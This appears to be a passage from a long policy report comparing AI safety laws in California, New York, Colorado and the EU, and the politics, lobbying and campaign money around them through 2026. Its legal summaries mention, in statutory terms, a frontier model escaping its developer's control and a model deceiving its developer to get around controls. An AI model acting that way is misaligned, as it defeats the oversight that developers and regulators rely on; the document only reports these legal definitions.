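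AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the new law, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or committed a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft "with no meaningful human oversight". SB 1047 would also have covered a model that only gave precise instructions to human hackers.

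Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the main duties. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set danger thresholds, test models against them, use outside evaluators and protect unreleased models from theft. Each company chooses its own thresholds, so the state mostly enforces the company's own commitments. These companies must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with every new model. Frontier developers with less revenue must publish only basic facts about each model, such as its intended uses, but they too must report serious incidents.

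A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger. Most such incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe. But even if nobody has died, a developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour and materially raises the catastrophic risk. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models that they use only internally. Consumer law would not cover these risks, since no customer uses the models.

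Only the attorney general can sue over these duties under SB 53, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that the main duties cover. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a late amendment cut the maximum from $10 million. The law requires no audits. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will therefore depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law protects whistleblowers only if they are employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. SB 1047 would also have protected other staff, contractors and unpaid advisers.

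New York narrowed its version in much the same way. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, because she thought it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that they cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final version does not require outside audits or protect whistleblowers.

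The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, but is tougher in several respects. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers must file an ownership statement, renew it every two years, and pay the running costs of a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can write further rules. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act exempts research by colleges.

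### Companion chatbots and automated decisions

Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act with most state AI laws, which concern bias, discrimination or the deception of consumers. California's SB 243, which Newsom approved two weeks after SB 53, protects people from one kind of product, the companion chatbot. The law defines this as a system that gives human-like answers, can meet a user's social needs and can keep up a relationship over many conversations. Anyone who offers one to Californians is an operator under the law, regardless of the company's revenue or how much computing power went into the model.

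California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for preventing the chatbots from producing material about suicide or self-harm, and to refer users at risk to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the child every three hours that the chatbot is an AI and that they should take a break, and it must take reasonable steps against sexually explicit images, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Operators must also warn users that these chatbots may not suit some minors (AGORA, *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)*, 2025).

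SB 243 has been in force since 1 January 2026. From July 2027, operators must also report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on their safeguards. These reports may not identify any user, according to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025). Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. Under SB 53, a family would instead have to persuade the attorney general to act.

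Colorado's law covers decisions rather than conversations. Its 2024 AI act would have imposed a duty of reasonable care on companies that made or used "high-risk" systems and required them to assess the systems' effects every year, but it never took effect. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 during a legal challenge. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that omits the duty of care and the annual assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

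The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers software that uses personal data to influence decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare or essential public services. A company must give notice that it uses such software. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain it in plain language and describe the software's role. The person can then correct false data and ask for a human review, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the power to overrule the decision and may not simply accept the software's output.

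Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce these rules, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, and must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation first. Legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one full-time employee. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warns that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it. The word "safety" appears in the law only in a closing clause that Colorado's legislators attach to many bills.

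| Law | Who must act | Harm it addresses | Who can sue | Money at stake | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | Attorney general | 10%, then 30%, of computing cost, plus damages | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | Attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | In force |
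| New York RAISE Act | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | Attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Starts January 2027 |
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Self-harm, and sexual content for minors | Anyone injured | Actual losses or $1,000 per violation | In force |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Makers and users of decision software | Unexplained or mistaken decisions | Attorney general | Up to $20,000 per violation | Due to start January 2027 |

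Legislators in both California and Colorado first tried to impose a general duty of reasonable care and ended up with duties to disclose. This happened to laws under both meanings of "AI safety". SB 243 kept more force because it covers one product and a few dangers, and because victims can sue under it.

### One European act with two systems

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 began as product-safety law. European regulators already sorted toys, lifts and medical devices by danger and required checks on the riskier ones before sale, and the act applies the same method to AI. It has four levels:

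- Banned uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, reading emotions at work or school, and manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm.
- High-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants, judging creditworthiness, or controlling a safety component of a machine. The maker must manage risks, check its data, keep records and allow for human oversight.
- Uses that call for openness. A chatbot's maker must make sure that people know they are talking to a machine, and the maker of an image or voice generator must mark its output as artificial.
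- Everything else, which carries almost no new duties.

Wang cites the bans, including the one on facial recognition, as an example of strict limits on AI in society. The facial recognition ban is only partial, because police may still scan crowds in some cases, such as a search for a missing child.

A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, which don't fit the four levels because one model can write poems, screen job applicants and find software flaws. The European Commission's first draft in 2021 had no such chapter. All makers of these models must document them and publish a summary of their training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, the act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". Its maker must then test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

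"Systemic risk" in the act is broader than "catastrophic risk" in SB 53 because it covers large-scale harm to public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, with no minimum number of deaths. The voluntary code of practice that experts drafted for the Commission in 2025 is closer to the catastrophic sense, singling out chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright.

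The two systems have fared differently since 2025. The bans took effect on schedule in February 2025, as did the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. The Commission gained the power to fine the makers of these models in August 2026. Most high-risk rules were also due that month, but the bodies writing the technical standards were late, and companies complained that they could not prepare without them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying these rules as part of a package to simplify digital law.

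The European Parliament and the member states' governments both backed fixed new dates in the spring of 2026, and their negotiators reached a deal in May. Companies would have until 2 December 2027 to comply for uses such as hiring and lending, and until 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as machinery and toys. Europeans who lose a job offer or a loan to faulty software would therefore wait longer for protection. The deal left the systemic-risk duties almost unchanged, and these already apply to the handful of companies with the largest models.

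The high-risk rules affect thousands of companies, many of them small, and need detailed standards for each kind of product, so their delay doesn't show that European politicians care more about catastrophe than about consumers. The same package also added one consumer protection, a ban on tools that make sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent.

### Five events under the same laws

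A law's scope is easier to judge from cases than from definitions. The first of the five events below is based on Sharon Brightwell's case, and the other four are invented. "Older law" means rules that predate AI statutes.

| Event | American state laws compared here | EU AI Act | Older law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A caller uses a cloned voice to steal $15,000 | None applies | Maker of the tool must mark its output | Fraud is a crime |
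| A company leaks its customers' chat records | None applies | Hardly applies | Privacy and data-breach law |
| A companion chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm | SB 243 | The ban on manipulation might apply | Negligence and product liability |
| An insurer replaces 400 claims handlers with software | None applies | Does not apply | Notice of mass layoffs |
| Hackers use a frontier model to cause $1.2 billion of damage | Depends on how far humans directed it | Systemic-risk duties | Computer crime law |

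The voice-clone fraud resembles "theft by false pretense," one of the crimes listed in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. But neither law covers it, because a person made the call and it would take more than 66,000 thefts of $15,000 in a single incident to exceed the $1 billion threshold. SB 243 doesn't apply because the cloning tool isn't a companion chatbot, and Colorado's law doesn't because the tool made no decision about the victim. Colorado's law also exempts fraud-prevention technology, which would include bank software that failed to flag the payment.

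In Europe, the maker of a voice-cloning tool must put a machine-readable mark in its audio. A mother who gets a call in her daughter's cloned voice can't hear the mark, although a telephone company might one day detect it. The criminal would also have to disclose that the voice is fake, which would defeat the purpose of the call. Fraud law covers the thief, if police can find one, and the toolmaker is otherwise subject only to general consumer law.

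A leak of chat records seems like a typical AI safety problem in the consumer sense, but none of the five state laws covers it. SB 53 counts the theft of a model's parameters as a critical safety incident if someone dies or is injured, but it doesn't count the theft of users' chat records. Colorado lets people correct personal data that influenced a decision, which doesn't help when the data are accurate and public. The EU left the matter to its General Data Protection Regulation, which normally gives companies 72 hours to notify the authorities of a breach. California's data-breach law covers only certain kinds of information, such as medical details linked to a name, so it might not cover an embarrassing conversation about something else.

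SB 243 was written for cases close to the teenager's. The family could sue if the operator's lack of proper safeguards caused the injury. SB 53 would not apply, because one death is far below its threshold of more than 50 casualties. SB 243's weak point is its definition of a companion. It leaves out customer service bots and stand-alone voice assistants, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* predicts uncertainty over whether it covers general-purpose chatbots. A teenager may confide in a program sold as homework help. In Europe the ban on manipulation might apply, but someone would have to show that the system exploited the child's age or distorted the child's behaviour.

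The layoffs fall outside every law in the comparison. The insurer abolished the whole claims department, so there was no decision about any individual to explain or correct. If software had instead ranked the 400 claims handlers and picked which ones to dismiss, Colorado's law would give each of them an explanation and a chance of human review, because its definition of "consumer" includes employees. The European high-risk rules would eventually cover that software too. American federal law requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, and European law requires them to consult workers' representatives. The state AI laws don't cover the fraud or the leak either, but both are wrongs under older law, whereas the layoffs are lawful.

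Suppose hackers asked a frontier model for instructions, chose the targets themselves and shut down a power grid, causing a billion dollars in damage. SB 1047 would have counted that as critical harm. It might not be a "catastrophic risk" under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which count a cyberattack only if the model acted with no meaningful human oversight. If the hackers had instead given the model a goal and left it to run for a week, lawyers could dispute whether anyone had meaningfully overseen it. If they had used the model to make a biological weapon, its expert-level help would be enough for the attack to count under both laws, with or without oversight.

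Even where SB 53 applies, it doesn't make the developer pay for the damage. The developer would owe a penalty if it hid the incident, lied about the risk or broke its own framework, but if it kept its promises it would owe nothing under the law, however weak those promises were. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek damages from a developer that failed to take reasonable care. European regulators can fine the maker of a systemic-risk model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for neglecting its duties, without having to show that the model acted alone.

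### Specific terms or one broad law

Williams and Winters (2025), writing for the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Consumer Federation of America, think the trouble begins with the term "AI" itself, because it groups together technologies that need different rules. Their *Specific Terms for Specific Risks* lists about two dozen technologies that people call AI, from ChatGPT and hiring software to spam filters and fingerprint readers, and points out that none of that year's "AI bills" covered all of them.

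Williams and Winters also argue that when a bill is about "AI", companies can present a modest rule as a threat to the whole technology, including a future cure for cancer, and legislators start to believe they don't understand the subject well enough to act. They advise lawmakers to name a type of system, a setting or a harm instead. Their examples are a ban on making intimate deepfakes of people without consent, compulsory accuracy and bias tests for decision software before it is sold, and a ban on chatbots that practise therapy.

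SB 243 follows this advice closely. So does SB 53, which names a type of model and a short list of events, although Williams and Winters hardly discuss the danger it concerns. Precise drafting therefore doesn't favour either meaning of "AI safety", but it does make the two harder to confuse, since SB 53's definition clearly doesn't cover phone scams.

Precise definitions cause problems too. Colorado's legislators avoided the term "AI" and instead covered technology that processes personal data and produces output that helps someone decide about a person. That definition was so broad that they had to exempt 14 technologies by name, including calculators and spell-checkers. The narrow phrase about human oversight in SB 53 may be a more serious problem, because it excludes the kind of attack that hackers are most likely to attempt.

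The main argument for one broad statute is that specific laws leave gaps like these. Legislators can only name harms they have thought of, and they usually think of them after someone has suffered. A general duty to take reasonable care would apply to the next product without a new bill. American consumer law has worked this way for decades. The federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices doesn't mention software or facial recognition, but the FTC was able to use it against Rite Aid's facial recognition system. General-purpose models also cross the boundaries between specific laws. The same chatbot may be used as both a tutor and a companion, and its maker could find one consistent duty easier to follow than a dozen definitions.

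Broad laws are harder to enforce fairly, though, because a company can't tell in advance what a court will consider reasonable. They also give every affected industry a reason to fight the same bill. The EU's act is really a collection of specific lists under one title rather than a broad law, and lawmakers had to reopen the whole text to delay one part of it.

Combining specific rules with a general duty of care seems more workable than relying on either alone. The rules would cover kinds of harm that have already happened, such as a chatbot's advice to a suicidal teenager, and the duty would cover harms nobody has foreseen. California and Colorado each drafted such a duty and then dropped it. Neither approach would help the insurer's 400 claims handlers, whose protection falls under labour law.

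## Votes, campaigns and alliances among groups worried about AI

The lobbying over California's AI bill helps to explain why legislators dropped the duty of care they had drafted for AI developers. It also helps to show how much the double meaning of "AI safety" matters in practice. The split may have set potential allies against each other, or the phrase may have been vague enough to bring them together. Both effects may also have been small compared with the influence of industry money and party politics.

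### The campaign over SB 1047

Three outside groups co-sponsored SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the group behind the 2023 extinction statement, wanted protection against catastrophe. Fortune (2024) described Encode Justice as a youth movement for "safe and equitable AI". Economic Security California Action campaigns on incomes and corporate power. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose writer backed the bill, "someone made some kind of deal" that merged another group's wish list with the safety advocates' own. The bill therefore also included plans for a public computing cluster for researchers and small companies.

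| Who | Position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio | For | Severe harm from the most capable models |
| More than 120 employees of leading AI companies | For | Companies can feasibly test for severe harm and guard against it |
| Lawrence Lessig and other academics | For | An incomplete law, but a step forward |
| SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union | For | Distrust of AI, fear for members' livelihoods |
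| Elon Musk | For | Long-standing worry about advanced AI |
| Anthropic | For, on balance, after amendments | Benefits probably greater than costs |
| OpenAI | Against | Slower innovation |
| Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which invest in start-ups | Against | Burden on start-ups and open models |
| Nancy Pelosi, former House speaker | Against | Good intentions but poor information |
| Representatives Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren | Against | Too little about present harms |
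| Fei-Fei Li, Stanford computer scientist | Against | Damage to open research, nothing on bias or deepfakes |

Google, Meta and the US Chamber of Commerce also opposed the bill. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) gives a similar list and describes a split that "does not follow traditional dividing lines", but it wrongly counts OpenAI as a supporter. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reports that OpenAI opposed the bill.

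Many of SB 1047's backers had no special interest in mass-casualty risks. They included the Service Employees International Union, with nearly two million members, the National Organization for Women, the Latino Community Foundation and ParentsTogether, a family advocacy group. According to *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety* (2024), many screen actors saw generative AI as an existential threat to their livelihoods. The bill would not have helped an actor whose studio replaced him with a digital double. The actors' union probably wanted to establish that legislators could impose duties on AI companies.

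The vague word "safety" probably didn't mislead these groups. Anyone who read the bill's definition of critical harm would have seen that it wasn't a law about deepfakes. The sponsors also recruited people openly. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund told KQED, a public broadcaster, that supporters need not find "AI-terminator-wakes-up-and-kills-everyone scenarios" plausible, and talked instead about hackers taking down infrastructure. Other supporters backed the catastrophic-risk bill for a consumer-protection reason, arguing that opponents were asking Californians to trust companies that had already failed to regulate themselves, especially over data privacy.

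The bill seems to have lost some allies because of the split. Lofgren, who represents part of Silicon Valley, wrote to Wiener that his bill was skewed towards hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination and lost jobs. Khanna, from a neighbouring district, said he wanted rules to protect workers and deal with deepfakes, but not the ones in this bill. According to Axios, Li told an interviewer in 2023 that AI's "catastrophic risks to society" included misinformation, disruption of work, bias and invasions of privacy. She is not an AI ethics researcher, and there seems to be little public record of where the best-known people in that field stood on SB 1047.

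All three had other reasons to object. Khanna and Lofgren represent many technology workers, and Li had just founded a company backed by Andreessen Horowitz. Their objections about present harms may have been sincere, but are weak evidence that they would have supported a bill covering those harms.

Later events suggest that the bill's burden on companies mattered more than its meaning of "safety". After his veto, Governor Newsom asked Li and two other scholars to lead a group on frontier models, and the group's report favoured transparency. SB 53 followed, with two of the same co-sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action. The California Assembly committee's analysis lists civil society groups, labour unions, AI safety groups and Anthropic among the bill's supporters. Like the vetoed bill, SB 53 did not cover bias or deepfakes, but it required far less of companies, and Newsom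 signed it.

### The Senate's 99–1 vote

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill by one vote. The bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate's commerce committee, continued to pursue the idea by linking it to federal broadband money. The ban would have covered rules on chatbots, hiring software, deepfakes and frontier models, so very different groups had a reason to oppose it.

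State officials defended their own powers. Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against the ban, and 17 Republican governors later did the same. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology, and parents' groups wanted states to be free to regulate chatbots. Populist Republicans disliked the technology companies and resented federal interference. Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the bill in the House, said she had not known it contained the ban and would otherwise have voted no. Groups worried about catastrophic risk, including Encode and the Future of Life Institute, wanted to save state bills such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Dario Amodei called a ten-year moratorium "far too blunt" in the *New York Times*.

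Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, nearly broke up this alliance. Her state had passed a law in 2024 against cloning musicians' voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that shortened the ban to five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses. It did not exempt rules on frontier AI. Even the exempted laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and child-safety advocates feared that companies would use those words to defeat the laws in court.

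Blackburn withdrew her support the next day, saying the provision could let technology companies go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 for her amendment to remove the ban. Even Cruz voted for it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it.

There was less agreement than the vote count suggests. Once the compromise had collapsed, senators who would have accepted it had little to gain by defending the ban. Blackburn and some of the child-safety groups might have accepted a more generous exemption, leaving the groups that feared extinction to fight the ban alone. But the vote is also evidence that the two camps could cooperate without a shared definition of safety, because both wanted states to keep the power to make AI laws.

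### Preemption after the vote

Republican leaders soon tried again to stop states from enforcing AI laws. In November, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that they were circulating new language. They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, but it was not in the final text. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI rules, except those on child safety.

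Trump gave no such exemption to laws on frontier models. The exemption also covered only the proposed legislation, so it did not bar the task force from suing over a child-safety law.

By March 2026, with elections approaching, Trump was making more concessions to public worry. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes "nods toward child safety" and towards protecting communities from higher electricity prices. In June the White House went further, according to Stan (2026), *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*. In negotiations, it offered to support the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act against unauthorised digital copies of people, and federal age checks in return for blocking state AI laws. Free-speech groups objected.

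In the same month two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft bill that would preempt state laws related to AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). It would probably override SB 53 and the RAISE Act but leave in place many state rules on AI products such as companion chatbots. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that the two also wanted to write existing federal AI programmes into law. A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

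Politicians who wanted preemption had learned to treat the two kinds of safety differently, offering concessions on child safety because parents vote and the harm is easy to describe. In *Understanding the Debate Over Online Child Safety*, Miller (2026) reported in July that the House had passed a bipartisan child safety package, and added that the debate was not about child safety alone. No comparable package protected state rules on catastrophic risk.

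Yet the alliance for state laws held to some extent. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported on 29 November that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which usually focuses on personal data, had contested every federal move to preempt state laws since December 2025. Congress had still not passed a general preemption law. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) think this could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight without ending the patchwork of state laws.

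### A statement against superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at nearly all mental tasks. The signers wanted the ban to last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed "safely and controllably".

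Hinton and Bengio signed, as they had in 2023. So did Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, and Prince Harry and Meghan, the Duchess of Sussex. Within weeks the institute had more than 100,000 signatures. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all signed the 2023 sentence on extinction, did not sign this one. Unlike the 2023 sentence, which set a priority, it would have stopped their companies from carrying out their announced plans.

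The signers used "safely" in the catastrophic sense, but the short preamble gave people other reasons to sign. It listed economic obsolescence, loss of freedom, dignity and control, dangers to national security and possible extinction. A worker who feared unemployment could support the statement without believing that machines would kill anyone. The preamble left out fraud, data leaks and bias, so the statement broadened the catastrophic-risk camp without merging it with the consumer-protection camp. Signing also required little commitment, since Bannon and Rice did not have to agree on who should enforce a ban or what to do about the AI already in use.

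Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the field had long kept the public out on purpose, because long blog posts, closed meetings and money had more influence on the people it wanted to reach. The 2025 statement was a clear change of approach, and not everyone who worries about AI welcomed it. When Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, took up extinction risk in 2026, Bender and Hanna (2026) objected on their podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*. Sanders shared much of their view of corporate power, but three years after the pause letter they still would not join a campaign built on fear of extinction.

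### New factions

Observers in 2023 usually described three camps. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* distinguished people who feared far-off disasters, people alarmed by practical problems with chatbots and deepfakes, and people who thought mainly of business or national security. The first two camps correspond roughly to the catastrophic-risk and consumer-protection meanings of "AI safety".

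By 2026 another group had appeared that cared little about either meaning of AI safety. In an interview by Qureshi (2026), the writer Jasmine Sun calls its members "AI populists". They see AI as the latest way for corporate elites to gain power at everyone else's expense, and in the United States they have mostly protested and voted against data centres. A few people have turned to violence. Someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and someone else shot at the home of a politician who had supported a data centre.

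Justen notes in *A guide to the AI tribes* that Bannon and Elizabeth Warren, a left-wing Democratic senator, ended up on the same side of an AI bill. Justen discloses that he works for a journalism centre whose main backer also funds much of the work on catastrophic risk. Bannon and Warren are both populists who had attacked large technology companies for years, which explains the pairing better than any theory about the word "safety".

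### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Two rival networks of super PACs formed around AI. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million and wanted light regulation and a national rulebook that would override state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, July 2026) describes how such committees also punished lawmakers who pushed state rules. The main donors were Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife Anna (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

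Public First formed a few months later to oppose it and called for stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Amodei gave the Public First network $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections. Each network had one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans, so the contest was as much between companies as between parties.

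The largest fight was the Democratic primary for a New York congressional seat. Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, and Public First supported him, because he had co-written the RAISE Act. Stan puts the spending at more than $8.1 million against him and about $15 million for him, while Sledge's analysis of federal records gives a combined $21.3 million, about 42% of the $50.7 million that the networks spent on primaries.

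Bores lost to Micah Lasher, even though Bores's side had spent nearly twice as much. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future helped defeat Bores without showing that the issue was unpopular. Money from Anthropic's side was not enough to elect Bores.

After that, the industry kept away from close races. Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending went to contested general elections. Leading the Future took a risk in South Carolina's Senate race, where it spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Public First described the result as a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either network lost, which undercuts that description because a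 general swing to the Democrats explains much of the result.

Much of the advertising had nothing to do with AI. The investigative group Bellingcat analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). One advertisement praised a Democrat in Utah who had "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement, and another promoted a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Voters who saw them learned the candidates' party but little about either meaning of AI safety.

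Gold (2026), in *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*, reported that a smaller group, Tomorrow Together, was spending $2.5 million against Senators Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas. Husted lost, but so did many other Republicans, and White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows that the cryptocurrency industry had spent tens of millions of dollars supporting him.

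The midterms suggest that industry money had less effect than both sides had expected. Rick Claypool of the consumer group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated public hatred of data centres, and of AI systems "that say they will automate jobs and maybe kill us all". Many voters probably linked those two fears as he did, but party loyalty and electricity prices seem to have mattered more than either.

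### How "safety" became "woke"

Conservative attacks on AI safety began with the filters on chatbots. When companies released generative models, they found that the models repeated lies and prejudices from the internet. Retraining the models would have taken months, so the companies added partial fixes known as guardrails. Axios reported in June 2024 that conservatives saw overzealous guardrails as proof that AI had become "woke", and that Elon Musk led an effort to redefine AI safety as the removal of limits on what a model may say. Musk told an audience that spring that AI "should not be taught to lie".

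Musk supported SB 1047 three months later. By then he could reject safety as protection from offensive or biased output and still demand it as protection from extinction. Other conservatives also separated the two meanings. In July 2025 Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in the federal government, telling agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. The order covered chatbots' output on race, sex and history, and left the dangers of advanced AI to other policies.

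That distinction weakened as Anthropic became the industry's main advocate of regulation. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry bends the rules to its own advantage. The Dossier, an outlet with a poor record for accuracy, made a more extreme accusation in *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is About Thought Control, Not Runaway Superintelligence*. The article called safety a "smokescreen for political censorship" and compared it with the campaign against misinformation during the Covid pandemic. As evidence it cited Anthropic's document on how its chatbot should behave, and it assumed the drafters were progressives who wanted to police opinion.

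In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it of "gambling with our lives", and his posts reached a very large audience. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 tweets with AI tools and sorted them into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", and arguing that existing liability law made regulation unnecessary. All nine became much more common after Coxon resigned. Johnston traced much of the activity to accounts linked to Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz and the White House. Trump wrote that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX".

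Johnston, who runs a group that monitors AI companies, began with accounts that were already attacking the safety movement, so his method can identify critics but cannot show that they coordinated or that they posted more than the movement's well-funded supporters. He also found critics without known industry ties, including a few on the left, and he acknowledges that safety groups deserve scrutiny too.

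Even so, the target of the word "woke" had clearly changed. In 2024 it meant a chatbot that refused to tell a joke or an image generator that drew the founding fathers inaccurately. By 2026 opponents used it for people who thought that AI might kill everyone. Because both causes were called "safety", it was easier to turn anger about one on the other. The vague term was supposed to help allies cooperate, but it helped their opponents more.

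### The smokescreen charge

Critics have long suspected AI companies of warning about catastrophe to increase their profits. Fortune (2023) quoted Andreessen's prediction that regulation would create "a cartel of government-blessed A.I. vendors", protected from start-ups and open-source rivals. The suspicion became much more common in September 2026, when Amodei called for slower development and Altman and Musk agreed.

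Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no real sign that Anthropic was holding back. He pointed out that Chinese firms had released models with many of the same abilities at a fraction of the cost. He also quoted the venture capitalist Roger McNamee, who thought that Anthropic and OpenAI were panicking before their planned share sales and that they wanted the government to ban competing open-source products "in the interest of safety". In a case that fits the distraction hypothesis, Legum noted that while Musk was praising AI safety, his company xAI was asking a court to block a Minnesota law against AI tools that make nude images of people without their consent.

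Warnings of AI catastrophe draw criticism from the left as well as the right. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) presents the threat of apocalypse as a way to "misdirect both opposition and regulation". In the libertarian magazine Reason, Matthew Petti argues that the safety movement is making AI less safe, because a ban on uncontrolled research would leave the technology with an unaccountable monopoly and deprive the public of the knowledge and tools it needs to defend itself. He thinks researchers and their critics share an "almost religious belief" in superintelligence that leads sincere people to bad policy.

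Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, answered the critics in October in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He separates three accusations against the companies: that they are advertising their products' power, that they want to distract people from present harms, and that they want rules only large firms can meet. He offers three arguments against all these accusations.

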